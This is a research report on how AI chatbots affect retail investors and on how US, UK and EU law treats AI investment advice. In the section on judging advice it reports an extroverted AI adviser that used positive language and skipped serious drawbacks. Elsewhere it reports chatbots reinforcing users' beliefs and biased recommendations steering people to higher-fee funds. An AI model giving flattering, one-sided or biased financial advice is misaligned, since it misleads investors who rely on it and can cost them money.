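Comparing investors who use ChatGPT with those who don't reveals little about its effects, because keen traders may be more likely to try new tools. A ChatGPT outage avoids this problem by creating what economists call a natural experiment. Everyone loses access at once, for reasons unrelated to share prices, such as a database fault or a power failure. If retail trading then falls below its level at the same time on ordinary days, the missing trades probably depended on ChatGPT.

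*When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (Xiaoxue He, 2026) examines 21 full ChatGPT outages from 2023 and 2024 that overlapped with American trading hours and lasted 101 minutes on average. For 2,340 stocks, it compares each five-minute interval during an outage with the same interval on the five previous trading days. Public trading records don't identify investors, so the study picks out retail trades by their prices, which are often a fraction of a cent better than the public quote.

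During ChatGPT outages, retail trading volume fell by 5.6% and the number of trades by 6.3%. The results were nearly the same when there was no company news or major economic announcement. In a placebo test that moved each outage back a day, the falls were not statistically significant, although the fall in the number of trades came fairly close (t = −1.64). The true effect could be larger if some investors switched to another chatbot, or smaller if some only postponed their trades.

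The outages also affected herding, in which many investors make similar trades at the same time. When ChatGPT was down, share prices moved together less. The strongest common pattern in their returns explained 11.4% of the variation, compared with 17.0% normally. Volatility fell by about 9%, and the part common to the whole market fell by 27.5%. He concludes that ChatGPT gives its users similar beliefs. Investors' errors largely cancel out when they misjudge a share in different ways, but not when they all get the same wrong answer from one model.

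The evidence that these common beliefs are wrong is weaker. A price move should last if it is based on good information and reverse if it is an overreaction. Outside ChatGPT outages, heavy retail selling predicted further falls over the next few minutes and a rebound after three to five days. The rebound was weaker during outages, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Buying during outages, however, was followed by lower three-day returns than buying at other times (t = −2.79), which suggests that ChatGPT may have improved buying decisions. The study has no data on individual accounts or on what anyone asked ChatGPT.

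Other researchers are more positive about ChatGPT's effects. A study by Cheng and colleagues, also based on outages, found that ChatGPT makes retail trading better informed. Even-Tov and colleagues found that during Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT, investors' holdings became more correlated and their portfolios more volatile, while their risk-adjusted performance did not change. ChatGPT may therefore help individual investors diversify while making them more alike as a group.

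### How far people follow a recommendation

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, measured how much of a recommendation people followed. In spring 2024, 400 South Korean employees with workplace pensions divided an imaginary pension balance among 11 products. They then saw an AI recommendation and could change their choices. A small cash bonus depended on how their final portfolio performed in a simulation.

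Half of the participants, chosen at random, saw an aggressive portfolio from GPT-4 Turbo, with 30% in the highest-risk products. The others saw a more conservative one from GPT-4o, with 10% in those products. Both models had used the same table of returns and risks.

After seeing the recommendation, 81% of participants changed their portfolios. Of these, 95% moved towards the advice, covering about half the distance on average. Overall, about 37% of the difference between the two recommendations appeared in the final portfolios. A short explanation of the advice had no detectable effect.

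The advice changed how much risk people took but not how much return they could expect for that risk. Although 27% of people believed their original portfolio had both a higher expected return and a lower risk than the AI's, this was true for only 3%.

Neither model had tailored its portfolio to the participant, so each person's risk depended partly on which model advised them. If people followed the advice in the previous section at the same rate, a 28-point change in the recommended proportion of shares would change their holdings by about 10 points. This is only a rough estimate, because the Korean participants saw a single fixed recommendation and weren't investing their own savings.

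People follow AI advice even though they trust it less than advice from a well-known bank. In August 2024, researchers showed 1,800 American investors a forecast that the S&P 500 would return 5% over the next year. The researchers attributed it to Goldman Sachs analysts, to Goldman Sachs analysts using AI, or to an AI model alone. Investors found the forecast less credible when AI was involved, and adjusted their own expectations less. In a second experiment with 600 people, naming ChatGPT as the source did not help. Goldman Sachs's reputation put the unnamed model at a disadvantage, but it can't explain the whole result, because investors also found the forecast less credible when the bank's own analysts used AI.

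*My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025), a field experiment at a large European savings bank, also found that customers value human involvement. They were more likely to follow AI advice when a banker had the final say over it, especially for riskier decisions. The study found that the banker did not make the advice worse and that customers ended up better off because they followed it more.

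### A chatbot instead of a search engine

Many retail investors have no banker to ask, so their alternative to a chatbot is a search engine or no research at all. *The double-edged mind* (Damm, Bauer and colleagues, 2026) compared all three in an experiment with 374 people. LeCompte describes the design in *Implications of LLM Use in Casual Investment Research*. Participants chose between an ordinary exchange-traded fund, a similar fund selected on environmental and social criteria, and cash, knowing only the names of the investments. They then did some research and chose again. The chatbot was Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, with its name hidden. For those who chose a fund, the payout depended on its return.

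People with the chatbot were significantly more likely to enter the stock market, and to stay in it, than people with a search engine or nothing. They also seemed to find investing less difficult and to feel more confident in their choices. Entering the market could benefit them, because people who keep long-term savings in cash miss the higher returns that shares usually earn. But the experiment doesn't show whether those who entered could afford to lose money. The house buyer in the earlier example would be better off staying out.

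Damm and colleagues also led participants to hold particular beliefs and found that those with the chatbot used it to confirm and strengthen those beliefs. This could happen even with an unbiased chatbot, because people could word their questions to get the answer they wanted. Training a model to be less sycophantic may therefore not prevent the problem if the user asks only for reasons to buy.

### Can people tell good advice from bad?

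In the best direct test, they mostly couldn't, though it used a small, old model. Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025), in *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?*, recruited 64 people, 60 of whom provided usable data. Each participant played an investor described in a short text, such as a cautious person who wanted regular dividends. An adviser based on Llama 3.1 8B asked about the investor's preferences and discussed four shares, one at a time, before the participant ranked them.

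The researchers compared this ranking with one based on a financial expert's scores. In the table, 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order. The interview counted as successful if the adviser correctly identified more than half of the investor's preferences.

| Adviser | All participants | After a successful interview | After a failed interview |
|---|---|---|---|
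| Not personalised | 0.11 | – | – |
| Personalised | 0.31 | 0.48 | −0.23 |
| Personalised and extroverted | 0.12 | 0.24 | −0.29 |
| Personalised and conscientious | 0.26 | 0.37 | −0.03 |

Personalised advice helped clients when the AI adviser had identified their preferences correctly, but steered them towards the wrong shares when it hadn't. In its interviews, the adviser identified 70% of preferences on average, compared with 85% for a human expert. For the investor who liked risk, it identified 53%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Some of these mistakes occurred because participants confused terms such as "growth" and "value" shares.

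Participants rated the personalised and non-personalised advisers similarly for trust, usefulness and understanding of the client's needs. They were keener to use the extroverted adviser again than the conscientious one (5.5 versus 4.9 on a seven-point scale), although their rankings were less accurate after talking to it. The extroverted adviser used more positive language and tended to skip over serious drawbacks.

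The difference in accuracy between the two personalities could be due to chance, because each comparison had only about 30 people ranking four shares. The participants were also playing a role, and people may examine advice about their own money more carefully. But the study shows that a client's satisfaction is a poor measure of the quality of advice.

How advice is written also affects how people judge it. In *Trustworthy FinAInce*, Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026) gave 285 American adults personal finance advice written in the style of an AI assistant, a certified planner or an online community. Every version had the same facts, figures and recommendation, and the source label was correct, wrong or missing.

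The style of the advice affected people's judgments more consistently than the label did, and they preferred the planner's style even without a label. Kapadia and colleagues point out that anyone can copy a professional's style without having the same expertise or accountability. People may therefore trust a chatbot that writes like a planner without good reason, even if it is clearly labelled as AI.

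### AI-written posts in investor forums

Investors can also come across AI-generated opinions without asking for them. *AI, Opinion Ecosystems, and Finance* (Hirshleifer, Peng and colleagues, 2025) studied posts from June 2022 to December 2024 on r/wallstreetbets and on Seeking Alpha, a subscription site whose editors review each article. The researchers used GPTZero, a commercial detector that was right 98% of the time on their test set, to estimate the probability that each text was AI-generated. The average probability peaked at 13.7% on Seeking Alpha in late 2023, before the site began to discourage AI-generated articles. On r/wallstreetbets it reached 7.1% by the end of 2024.

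On r/wallstreetbets, AI use was 44–55% higher after periods of heavy retail buying. Trading and volatility increased after AI posts, and the odds of an extreme one-day price jump rose by 44% over the next week. A reader who buys during such a jump may pay a price that won't last. But the posts may not have caused the jumps, since excitement about a share could lead people both to write AI posts and to trade.

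AI articles on Seeking Alpha preceded calmer trading, and very bullish ones were also followed by a gain of 0.35% over the next week. That gain needs confirmation, because *Social Finance in the Age of AI*, the July 2025 draft of the same research (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2025), found that AI content did not predict future returns on either site. Hirshleifer and colleagues suggest that editors may account for the difference between the forums. The readers also differ greatly. Seeking Alpha's average user reports a household income of $321,000 and is likely to have more investing experience than a typical r/wallstreetbets user.

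### Six ways to lose out

| Harm | Main evidence | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Losses on poor picks | People who say that AI advice cost them money | Self-reported loss, rarely tied to an investment |
| Returns forgone through caution | Projections for fictional clients | Simulation |
| Risk the investor can't afford | Tests of advice, and experiments on how far people follow it | Inference |
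| Needless costs | Biased AI advice about funds with different fees | Experiment |
| Crowded trades | Market data from ChatGPT outages | Natural experiment for herding, inference for investors' losses |
| Lack of compensation | The legal status of chatbots | Inference |

The most widely quoted figure for losses from chatbots' financial advice comes from a 2025 poll of 2,000 American adults by Pearl.com, a platform that sells professional services. PBS News' *take a chatbot's 'confidence' with a grain of salt* (2026) repeats the poll's finding that 19% had lost more than $100 by following such advice. According to the Ohio Society of CPAs' *Poll* (2025), only 20% had acted on it. If both percentages refer to all the adults polled, nearly everyone who followed the advice lost that much, which is hard to believe. Pearl.com also didn't ask how people had lost the money, so the 19% could include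 people who lost it through tax penalties or bad purchases.

In a Harris Poll for NerdWallet, 29% of Americans who had acted on a chatbot's personal finance advice said it had hurt their finances, and 39% said it had helped. The same person can report both help and harm. According to Fortune (2025), most millennials and Gen Z adults who had used AI for financial advice said it helped, but more than half said they had made a bad decision. None of these polls separates investments from other money matters or checks the answers against account records. Respondents may also credit or blame the chatbot for gains and losses that were due to luck.

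Studies of chatbots' share picks, by contrast, measure returns properly, but nobody had invested in the portfolios. Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk, for example, found errors that could easily lead to a loss, but they did not observe one.

Court cases might provide better records, but those reported so far concern other kinds of advice. Daily Journal's *Business owner sues OpenAI over ChatGPT's allegedly faulty legal guidance* (2026) reports that a California business owner sued in July 2026 over confidentiality agreements and other business and legal guidance from ChatGPT. Another complaint that month, Tech Justice Law Project's *Winters Complaint* (2026), concerns medical advice. No court has yet decided the allegations in either case.

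Two financial cases involve real losses but not bad advice from a chatbot. Claims Journal's *Fake WhatsApp-Fueled Trades Bilked Investors, SEC Says* (2026) reports that hundreds of small investors lost more than $15 million in fake AI stock-trading schemes. This was ordinary fraud that used the promise of AI to attract investors. Finder's *What happens to your money if your AI trading agent makes a mistake* (2026) describes a trading bot that made a payment error, sending someone $250,000 instead of a small tip.

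The shortage of cases is only weak evidence that losses are rare. An investor who loses $3,000 on a chatbot's tip has little reason to hire a lawyer, and she would struggle to prove that the advice was unreasonable rather than unlucky. American shares have also risen strongly since ChatGPT appeared, so many poor picks will still have made money.

The King's College London estimate that caution could cost an investor up to £42,000 in returns is a projection for fictional clients, and no one has measured such a shortfall in real accounts. In the experiment by Damm and colleagues, the chatbot led more people to invest, which suggests that the opposite effect is also possible.

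Bakshi and colleagues, among others, have shown that advice depends heavily on stated risk tolerance, and Choi and colleagues showed that people take more risk when a recommendation is more aggressive. These findings make it likely that some people take risks they can't afford. Showing this would require following real users until they needed their money, which none of these studies did.

**Needless costs.** Greubel, Guhling and Herweg asked people to set up a savings plan with one of two providers. Both offered funds that tracked the same imaginary index, so they differed mainly in fees. According to the University of Bayreuth (2026), biased AI recommendations steered even some people who would otherwise have chosen the best option away from it. The experiment shows that a provider could use a biased chatbot to influence customers' choices, but not that any provider does so.

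A small difference in fees adds up. If a fund returns 5% a year, $10,000 grows to about $26,500 in 20 years. An extra charge of one percentage point a year reduces that to about $21,900.

If ChatGPT prompts many people to buy the same share at once, they push up the price they pay, and if they sell together, they push down the price they receive. The outage study found that the effective spread, a measure of the cost of trading immediately, narrowed by 4.4% when ChatGPT was unavailable. Spreads on large companies' shares are already tiny, so the cost to someone who trades a few times a year is probably trivial. A rush to sell in a crisis could cost them much more, but the study provides no evidence on that.

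**Lack of compensation** makes the other harms worse because investors bear the whole loss. In an opinion piece, *The AI advice gap*, Mykuliak (2026) argues that AI financial advice has "no regulator, no safety net". The law is more complicated and differs between countries, but Britain's official compensation schemes, for example, generally don't cover advice from a general-purpose chatbot. Finder also reports that users are responsible for a trading bot's mistakes.

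### What investors would otherwise do

Whether AI advice harms an investor on balance depends on what she would have done without it. In a national survey cited by Kapadia and colleagues, 32% of American adults who had sought financial guidance in the past year used a professional adviser, while 73% did research on the internet, 35% asked family members and 26% used news or social media. Many people used several sources, so a chatbot often adds to other advice instead of replacing it.

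A good adviser is probably better than a chatbot at asking when the client needs her money, and in many countries a client can complain about unsuitable advice. But advisers are expensive, and a 1% fee would have used up almost all of the advisers' advantage in the King's study. Choi and colleagues cite research showing that the investors who would benefit most from advice are often the least likely to get it or follow it.

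Investors who would otherwise follow tips on social media may well be better off with a chatbot, especially if they ask it about broad funds instead of individual shares. But no study has randomly assigned real investors to use a chatbot or social media and compared their returns.

The case for chatbots is strongest for people who would otherwise leave long-term savings in cash. In Michigan Public's *AI chatbots are offering financial advice. Should you trust them?* (2026), Choukhmane says AI advice tends to push people towards "saving more, participating more in the stock market". If cash earns 2% a year, $10,000 becomes about $14,900 in 20 years. The overpriced fund in the earlier example would leave the investor with about $7,000 more, provided it earned the assumed return and she didn't have to sell after a fall.

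## When does an AI answer count as investment advice in the United States, and what duties follow?

A registered adviser or broker in the United States owes its customers the same duties whether a person or a program writes the advice. The maker of a general-purpose chatbot is neither, so its duties are less clear. The Investment Advisers Act of 1940 may cover some of the chatbot's answers about shares, but no court or regulator seems to have decided this.

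### Who is an investment adviser?

The Investment Advisers Act of 1940 requires most investment advisers to register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) or a state. It defines an adviser as any person who, "for compensation, engages in the business of advising others", directly or in writing, about the value of securities or whether to buy or sell them. A company counts as a person, so the Act would apply to a chatbot's developer and not to the model.

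The easiest part of the test is whether the advice concerns securities. Reporting a company's revenue isn't advice, but telling someone to buy its shares at $40 plainly is. Predicting that the price will rise probably is too, because it implies that the shares are worth more than they cost. In a 1987 release that lawyers still rely on, SEC staff said that comparing securities with other kinds of investment can also count. Suggesting that someone move savings from a bank account into share funds could therefore qualify, even without naming a fund.

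Under the same release, a company is in the business of giving advice if it presents itself as an adviser, charges separately for advice, or gives specific advice on more than rare occasions. Kirsch and Hanna (2012) use similar headings in their treatise on the Act. OpenAI's disclaimer that ChatGPT is not a registered adviser helps it argue that it doesn't present itself as one. But the disclaimer doesn't change how often ChatGPT gives specific advice, and with several million Americans acting on AI answers, OpenAI would find it hard to argue that such advice is rare.

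Compensation is more contentious. The staff release defines it as any economic benefit, which need not be a separate fee or come from the person who gets the advice. On that reading, a $20 monthly subscription counts as compensation if the subscriber gets share recommendations for it. A provider would argue that the subscription pays for a general assistant, since the price is the same for someone who only asks for recipes.

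The Act's list of exclusions weakens that reply. It exempts lawyers, accountants, engineers and teachers whose advice is "solely incidental" to their profession, according to CustomsMobile's copy of the US Code. Their clients mostly pay for something other than investment advice, so if such payments never counted as compensation, Congress would have had little need to exempt them. The Act has no similar exemption for software companies. The argument is weaker for users on a free plan, because the SEC would have to point to some other benefit to the company, such as advertising revenue.

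### Lowe's newsletter and its telephone hotline

A company that meets the definition can still fall outside the Act as the publisher of a "bona fide" newspaper, magazine or financial publication "of general and regular circulation". The leading interpretation of this exclusion is the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Lowe v. SEC* (1985).

Christopher Lowe ran a registered advisory company until 1981, when the SEC revoked its registration. He had several convictions, including one for misappropriating a client's money. He kept selling newsletters that told readers which shares to buy, sell or hold. The main one had between 3,000 and 19,000 subscribers and advertised a telephone hotline for current information. The SEC sued to stop the newsletters, arguing that Lowe was acting as an unregistered adviser.

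All eight justices who took part sided with Lowe, but for different reasons. Five held that the newsletters fell within the publisher exclusion. They read "bona fide" to mean genuine, disinterested comment instead of promotion. The main newsletter was supposed to come out twice a month and had produced only eight issues in 15 months, but they accepted the circulation as regular because Lowe had not timed the issues to market events.

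The majority distinguished mainly between personal and impersonal advice. Recommending a particular share doesn't by itself make a newsletter personal. The newsletter falls outside the Act as long as communications with subscribers "remain entirely impersonal" and don't develop into the kind of relationship an adviser has with a client.

The other three justices thought Lowe was an adviser. Justice White pointed out that the definition expressly includes advice given through publications, and that 165 of the roughly 750 firms that registered in the Act's first year sold only uniform publications. If every impersonal publication were excluded, those words in the definition would have very little effect. White still voted for Lowe, because banning the newsletters outright would have violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

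The telephone hotline in Lowe v. SEC is the part of the case most like a chatbot, but the justices did not have to rule on it. The trial court had barred Lowe from giving subscribers information by telephone, by individual letter or in person, and he did not challenge that part of the order.

### One question about one share

Suppose an investor tells a chatbot nothing about herself and asks whether Northmill, the invented company from earlier, is a buy at $40. The chatbot says yes.

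The provider can argue that its answer is impersonal comment, because anyone who asks the question gets much the same answer, and it concerns Northmill's prospects rather than the investor's finances. The provider has no control over her money and, presumably, no stake in Northmill. Requiring a company to hold a licence before giving an opinion on a share would also raise the free-speech problem that the majority in *Lowe* interpreted the Act to avoid.

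The SEC could answer that the chatbot's reply is not a publication. The chatbot wrote it for one reader, who may have asked because the price had just fallen, and nobody else will see it. That looks more like a hotline call than a newsletter. The U.S. Supreme Court also noted that the SEC had not shown any "individualized, investment-related interactions" between Lowe and his subscribers, and a chat about Northmill could well be such an interaction.

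The answer resembles a newsletter in content, but it is delivered privately, like advice from a hotline. The reasoning in *Lowe* is mostly about content, which favours the provider, but "general and regular circulation" describes a form of delivery that a private chat doesn't have. The provider's best argument, that the content isn't tailored to the investor, fails if she adds that she is 34, has $20,000 and doesn't mind risk, or if the chatbot draws the same facts from a linked account or an earlier conversation.

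| Answer | Advice about securities? | Could the publisher exclusion apply? |
|---|---|---|
| "Northmill's sales rose 6% last year" | No | Not needed |
| "Northmill should recover within a year" | Probably | Arguably |
| "Northmill is a buy at $40" | Yes | Arguably |
| "Put $5,000 of your $20,000 into Northmill" | Yes | Very unlikely |

Even without the exclusion, the SEC would have to prove that the provider was in the business of giving advice and received compensation for it.

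Two court decisions from 2000, on online stock tips and trading software, suggest how a court might reason. In the first, the SEC had accused Yun Soo Oh Park, who sold stock picks over the internet, of fraud under the Act. Park argued that the advice was not personalised, but a federal court in Chicago refused to dismiss the case, and Park later settled. The second concerned a program that told customers when to buy and sell currency futures. The sellers had told customers to follow its signals mechanically, and a federal appeals court in New York held that free-speech protection did not excuse them from registering under the commodities laws. By that logic, a chatbot's explanation, which an investor can weigh and reject, has a stronger claim to free-speech protection than an AI agent's instruction to trade.

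State law may be stricter for providers. According to commentary reproduced by the Maine Legislature, the drafters of a model state securities law rewrote the publisher exclusion in response to *Lowe*. In states that adopted that version, such as Nevada, the exclusion does not cover advice based on each client's specific investment situation, so the provider in the $5,000 example could not rely on it.

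A provider that qualifies as a publisher is still subject to the general laws against fraud. The majority in *Lowe* noted that the SEC had already used its main anti-fraud rule, Rule 10b-5, against a newsletter publisher. But fraud requires deception, so an honest mistake in a chatbot's answer about Northmill isn't fraud.

### What advisers and brokers owe their customers

An investment adviser is a fiduciary, which means it must put the client's interests ahead of its own. The SEC's 2019 interpretation divides this obligation into a duty of care and a duty of loyalty. Under the duty of care, the adviser must understand the client's objectives well enough to give advice in her best interest, and must monitor her investments to the extent their agreement requires. An adviser has a problem with this duty if its AI recommends putting 90% of the money for next year's house deposit in shares.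 The duty of loyalty requires the adviser to disclose conflicts of interest fully enough for the client to give informed consent, including the conflict that arises when its AI favours the adviser's own expensive funds.

Brokers can give some advice without becoming advisers if it is "solely incidental" to their brokerage business and they receive "no special compensation" for it. A monthly fee required to use an AI assistant, such as Robinhood's Cortex, might count as special compensation if the assistant gives advice. Robinhood could reply that its fee also pays for other benefits and that Cortex gives no recommendations.

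Since June 2020, brokers that make recommendations to retail customers have had to follow the SEC's Regulation Best Interest. It has four parts:

1. **Disclosure.** The broker must tell the customer about its fees, the limits of its service and its conflicts of interest.
2. **Care.** It must understand the investment's risks, rewards and costs, and have a reasonable basis for believing that the recommendation is in this customer's best interest.
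3. **Conflicts.** It must have written policies to identify its conflicts and to disclose, reduce or remove them.
4. **Compliance.** It must have policies designed to make sure that it follows the rule.

The care obligation requires a broker to consider the customer's age, other investments, finances, tax status, experience, goals, time horizon, need for cash and risk tolerance. An assistant that relies mainly on risk tolerance, the heuristic collapse Ross and Lo described, would struggle to meet it. Unlike an adviser's duty, the broker's duty applies when the broker makes a recommendation and does not normally require monitoring the account afterwards.

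FINRA, which oversees American brokers, has separate rules on what firms may tell the public. Its Rule 2210 requires communications to be fair and balanced. As of 2025, the rule also barred firms from predicting or projecting performance, with a few exceptions, such as a price target in a research report, if the target has a reasonable basis and the report explains the risks. FINRA proposed in 2023 to relax the ban for institutions and some wealthy investors, so a firm designing an assistant should check the latest version. FINRA has also said that firms are responsible for their communications whether a person or AI produces them.

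Customers cannot easily get compensation for a breach of these duties. The Supreme Court held in 1979 that clients cannot sue for damages under the Advisers Act, though they can cancel an illegal contract and recover their fees. Regulation Best Interest created no new right to sue. Brokerage customers usually take their claims to arbitration at FINRA.

### A brokerage assistant that calls a share "bullish"

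Suppose a broker's AI assistant calls Northmill "bullish". Regulation Best Interest applies only if this is a recommendation. The SEC and FINRA have no fixed definition of "recommendation". They ask whether the customer could reasonably see the message as a call to action, and a message tailored to one customer is more likely to qualify. The table gives a likely reading of the rules, not any regulator's decision.

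| What the customer sees | A recommendation? | A prediction under FINRA's rule? |
|---|---|---|
| "Twelve of 15 analysts are bullish on Northmill" | Probably not | Probably not, if accurate and balanced |
| "Northmill: bullish", shown to every customer | Arguable | Probably |
| "You have $8,000 in cash, and Northmill looks bullish", with an order ticket already filled in | Almost certainly | Probably |

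Customers generally take "bullish" to mean that the price will rise. A broker might argue that the second label describes only recent news, but that would be more convincing if the screen said "recent news: mostly positive".

If the label is a recommendation, the broker needs a reasonable basis for it. Current models predicted gains far too often in the test by Guo and colleagues, so their verdicts are a weak basis unless the firm has corrected for this bias. The broker also has to consider the customer. If her account information shows that she needs the $8,000 for a house deposit, the message in the last row would probably breach the care obligation even if Northmill's share price later doubled.

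These rules give brokers a strong reason to limit their assistants to explanations. A general-purpose chatbot can call a share a buy without its maker having to follow the brokerage rules. According to PaymentsJournal, Robinhood's chief legal counsel, Daniel Gallagher, complained about this difference at FINRA's annual conference, arguing that sending investors to outside sources for advice is "not good policy". Robinhood competes with those sources for customers' attention, but Gallagher is right that the lighter rules apply to the companies with less experience giving advice.

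### From robo-advisers to "super intelligence"

SEC staff confirmed in February 2017 guidance that robo-advisers have the same fiduciary duty as other registered advisers. Their main recommendations were that firms should explain how the algorithm works and what it leaves out, test and monitor the software, and use questionnaires that collect enough information for suitable advice. Firms should also deal with inconsistent answers, for instance by alerting a client whose replies conflict. This would help with the unstable risk ratings described earlier, but the guidance covers only firms that are already advisers.

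In July 2023 the SEC proposed a tougher rule for brokers and advisers that use predictive technology. According to the law firm Cohen Milstein, the rule would have barred them from using AI in ways that put their own interests ahead of investors', and required them to keep written policies and records. Disclosing a conflict would not have been enough, so a trading app could not have kept a feature that encouraged excessive trading just by warning customers about it. Critics objected to the rule's cost, its possible harm to innovation and its broad definition of the technology covered. The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025, along with 13 others. The rule would not have applied to a chatbot developer that was neither a broker nor an adviser.

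The SEC's enforcement cases have been about exaggerated claims of using AI, often called AI washing. In March 2024 two advisory firms, Delphia and Global Predictions, agreed to pay a combined $400,000. Delphia had falsely claimed to use clients' data in its machine-learning models, and Global Predictions had falsely called itself the first regulated AI financial adviser. Gurbir Grewal, then the SEC's enforcement director, urged investors to ask questions about such claims, according to Regulatory Compliance Watch's *SEC Enforcement Director Grewal addresses AI washing cases*. The cases show that an adviser can't lie about its AI, but they did not address whether any AI's advice was suitable.

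The SEC's current leadership prefers to apply existing rules. In a May 2026 speech (*Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility*), Chairman Atkins rejected the idea that AI needs an entirely new regulatory regime. He said that firms "remain responsible for the outcomes of the tools that they deploy" and that the SEC will not dictate which models they use. By October, the agency's director of investment management was telling advisers not to wait for AI guidance, according to The Professions Cloud's *The SEC Says Don't Wait for AI Guidance* (2026).

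SEC examiners have been more active. The law firm Dorsey (2025) reports that, under the priorities for the year to September 2026, they checked whether firms' claims about AI were accurate and whether automated advice met regulatory obligations. Almazora (2026), in *SEC’s 2027 exam priorities put RIA conflicts and cyber risks in focus*, reports that the next year's priorities include threats from "super intelligence", conflicts over fees, complex products and new reviews under Regulation Best Interest. "Super intelligence" here means AI in general, because an executive order of 29 September told federal agencies to use the term in place of "artificial intelligence", as Hunter (2026) explains in *Six Takeaways From the SEC’s 2027 Exam Priorities*.

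Examiners are also asking how advisers train and supervise employees who use AI, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC examination requests reveal a focus on technology and training* (2026). The SEC had not announced any fines over such use by mid-November. EconoTimes' *SEC Enforcement Chief Says AI Disclosures Could Trigger Action* (2026) reports that the agency's enforcement director, David Woodcock, has concentrated on AI companies' statements to their own investors. Law360's *The SEC Is Reading Your Corporate AI Disclosures* adds a second target, fraudsters who use AI to deceive people on social media, but neither category covers bad share tips from a chatbot that isn't being used to deceive.

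### AI agents and 13 questions from Congress

Regulators may have to decide sooner when an AI answer counts as investment advice because of AI agents that trade. In May 2026, Robinhood launched an AI trading service that uses outside agents customers connect to their accounts, according to InvestmentNews' *Robinhood just made a bold move into AI-powered trading* (2026).

Seven House Democrats sent the SEC 13 questions about such arrangements on 23 June (Foster and Sherman, 2026). They noted that brokers disclaim any control or supervision of the agents. They asked whether a customer's choice of an outside agent reduces the broker's duties, including those under Regulation Best Interest, and when an agent or its developer must register as a broker or adviser. They also asked whether the SEC has enough authority or needs new legislation, and urged it to revisit the issues in the withdrawn 2023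 proposal.

The letter's signatories asked for answers by 31 July. *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?*, a post on the personal blog elmerdata.ai (2026), reports that the SEC had not replied publicly by 13 August. No reply seems to have appeared since. That may not mean much, because the signatories belong to the minority party and cannot force the agency to respond.

The blog also identifies a gap in Atkins's principle that firms are responsible for the tools they deploy. A broker that builds an assistant has clearly deployed it. But when the broker supplies the account, a developer supplies the agent and the customer connects them, each can say that another party deployed the agent. Under Regulation Best Interest, the broker's strongest argument is that it recommended nothing and only carried out the customer's orders. The developer's position is weaker than that of a developer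 whose chatbot only answers questions. It is hard to describe a developer as a publisher when its agent chooses trades for one person's account, and in *Lowe* the majority thought it significant that the SEC had not shown that Lowe had any authority over subscribers' money.

Atkins announced no rule on agentic trading in his July statement on the regulatory agenda, the blog reports, and no bill or state action from 2026 seems to have settled when a chatbot's developer must register. But in February, Brian Daly, the SEC's director of investment management, listed "Would it require registration as an investment adviser?" among the questions that an AI model may raise, according to the law firm Cadwalader.

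As of December 2026, neither the SEC nor any court appears to have publicly treated the provider of a general-purpose chatbot as an investment adviser. WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026) reports that the SEC's total enforcement actions fell to 348 in the year to September, which doesn't suggest that the agency is eager to bring a test case. For now, an American who asks a chatbot whether to buy a share should assume that its maker accepts none of an adviser's duties, even if the answer reflects her age, savings and plans.

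## How do Britain and the European Union regulate AI investment advice?

Britain and the European Union hold an authorised investment firm to the same standards whether a person or a program writes its advice. They differ over unlicensed companies. In Britain, the legal definition of advice is wide enough to cover a bare "buy" from a chatbot, but the FCA treats general-purpose chatbots as outside its remit. EU law counts only personal recommendations as investment advice and has separate rules for published verdicts.

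### What counts as advice in Britain

A company needs authorisation to carry on a regulated activity in the United Kingdom by way of business, and advising on investments is one of those activities. The FCA's *PERG 8.24 Advising on investments* is part of the regulator's guidance on its perimeter, the boundary between activities that need authorisation and those that don't. It divides the legal definition into five conditions:

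1. The investment is a security or one of a few other types that the law covers.
2. It is a particular investment.
3. The person receives the advice as an investor or potential investor.
4. The communication is advice and not just information.
5. It concerns the merits of buying, selling or holding the investment, or of a similar step.

Much of what chatbots recommend doesn't involve a particular investment. If a chatbot tells the house buyer from earlier to put 90% of her deposit into shares, that is terrible advice, but it isn't regulated because it is generic. Naming a fund would meet the condition that regulated advice involve a particular investment. American law may be stricter about generic advice.

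The FCA uses worked examples to separate advice from information. An unauthorised firm that rates funds by whether it thinks they are good value is probably giving regulated advice, because "good value" implies that a fund is worth buying. A firm that passes on a widely used independent rating without endorsing it is probably giving only information. By the same reasoning, a chatbot that reports analysts' ratings of Northmill, the invented company from earlier, is giving information, but one that calls the shares cheap is probably giving advice.

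None of the five conditions requires the advice to be personal. Since January 2018, however, most authorised firms have needed permission to give investment advice only if they make personal recommendations, according to the FCA's *Changes to the Regulated Activities Order*. An authorised broker can therefore tell all its customers that Northmill is a buy without holding that permission, while an unauthorised company generally needs authorisation to do the same. In its *Perimeter guidance on personal recommendations on retail investments* (2018), the FCA reminded unauthorised firms that they cannot carry on any activity within the wider definition of advice.

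### When a recommendation becomes personal

British law defines a personal recommendation as described earlier, but excludes anything a firm issues exclusively to the public. The FCA's *PERG 8.30B Personal recommendations* explains how the definition applies to websites and other software, and much of it fits chatbots well.

A customer's circumstances include her income, marital status and appetite for risk. A firm that considers only some of these can still make a personal recommendation, and so can a firm that considers none of them but presents its recommendation as based on them. If an authorised firm's AI showed the heuristic collapse that Ross and Lo described, mentioning a client's age and debts without using either, its answer would therefore still be a personal recommendation, though a bad one.

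Information from an earlier conversation can count too. If a customer has told a firm about her finances and returns through the same channel for a similar service, she can reasonably expect the firm to use what it knows. An AI assistant with a memory feature creates the same expectation.

In the FCA's view, a website that lets a customer tick "low risk" and then lists every low-risk fund it sells is not making a personal recommendation, because it is only filtering a catalogue. It probably is making one if it responds to her choice with a suggested portfolio and a percentage for each product. Anyone can visit the website, but the portfolio doesn't count as public, since only she receives it.

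A disclaimer may help a firm avoid giving a personal recommendation by accident, but a legalistic one is unlikely to be enough. If the firm tells a customer that an investment would suit their needs, it is probably still making a personal recommendation, even if it adds "this is not advice".

### The FCA's position and the case against it

In its March 2026 perimeter report, the FCA said that people who use ChatGPT or Claude for financial decisions "aren't receiving regulated advice", because these tools are not set up for financial advice or research. A language model that a company deploys specifically to give financial advice probably falls within the regulatory perimeter. The FCA listed general-purpose chatbots among "other issues" outside its remit, rather than among those where it wanted the law to change, and said it would concentrate on helping consumers understand the boundary.

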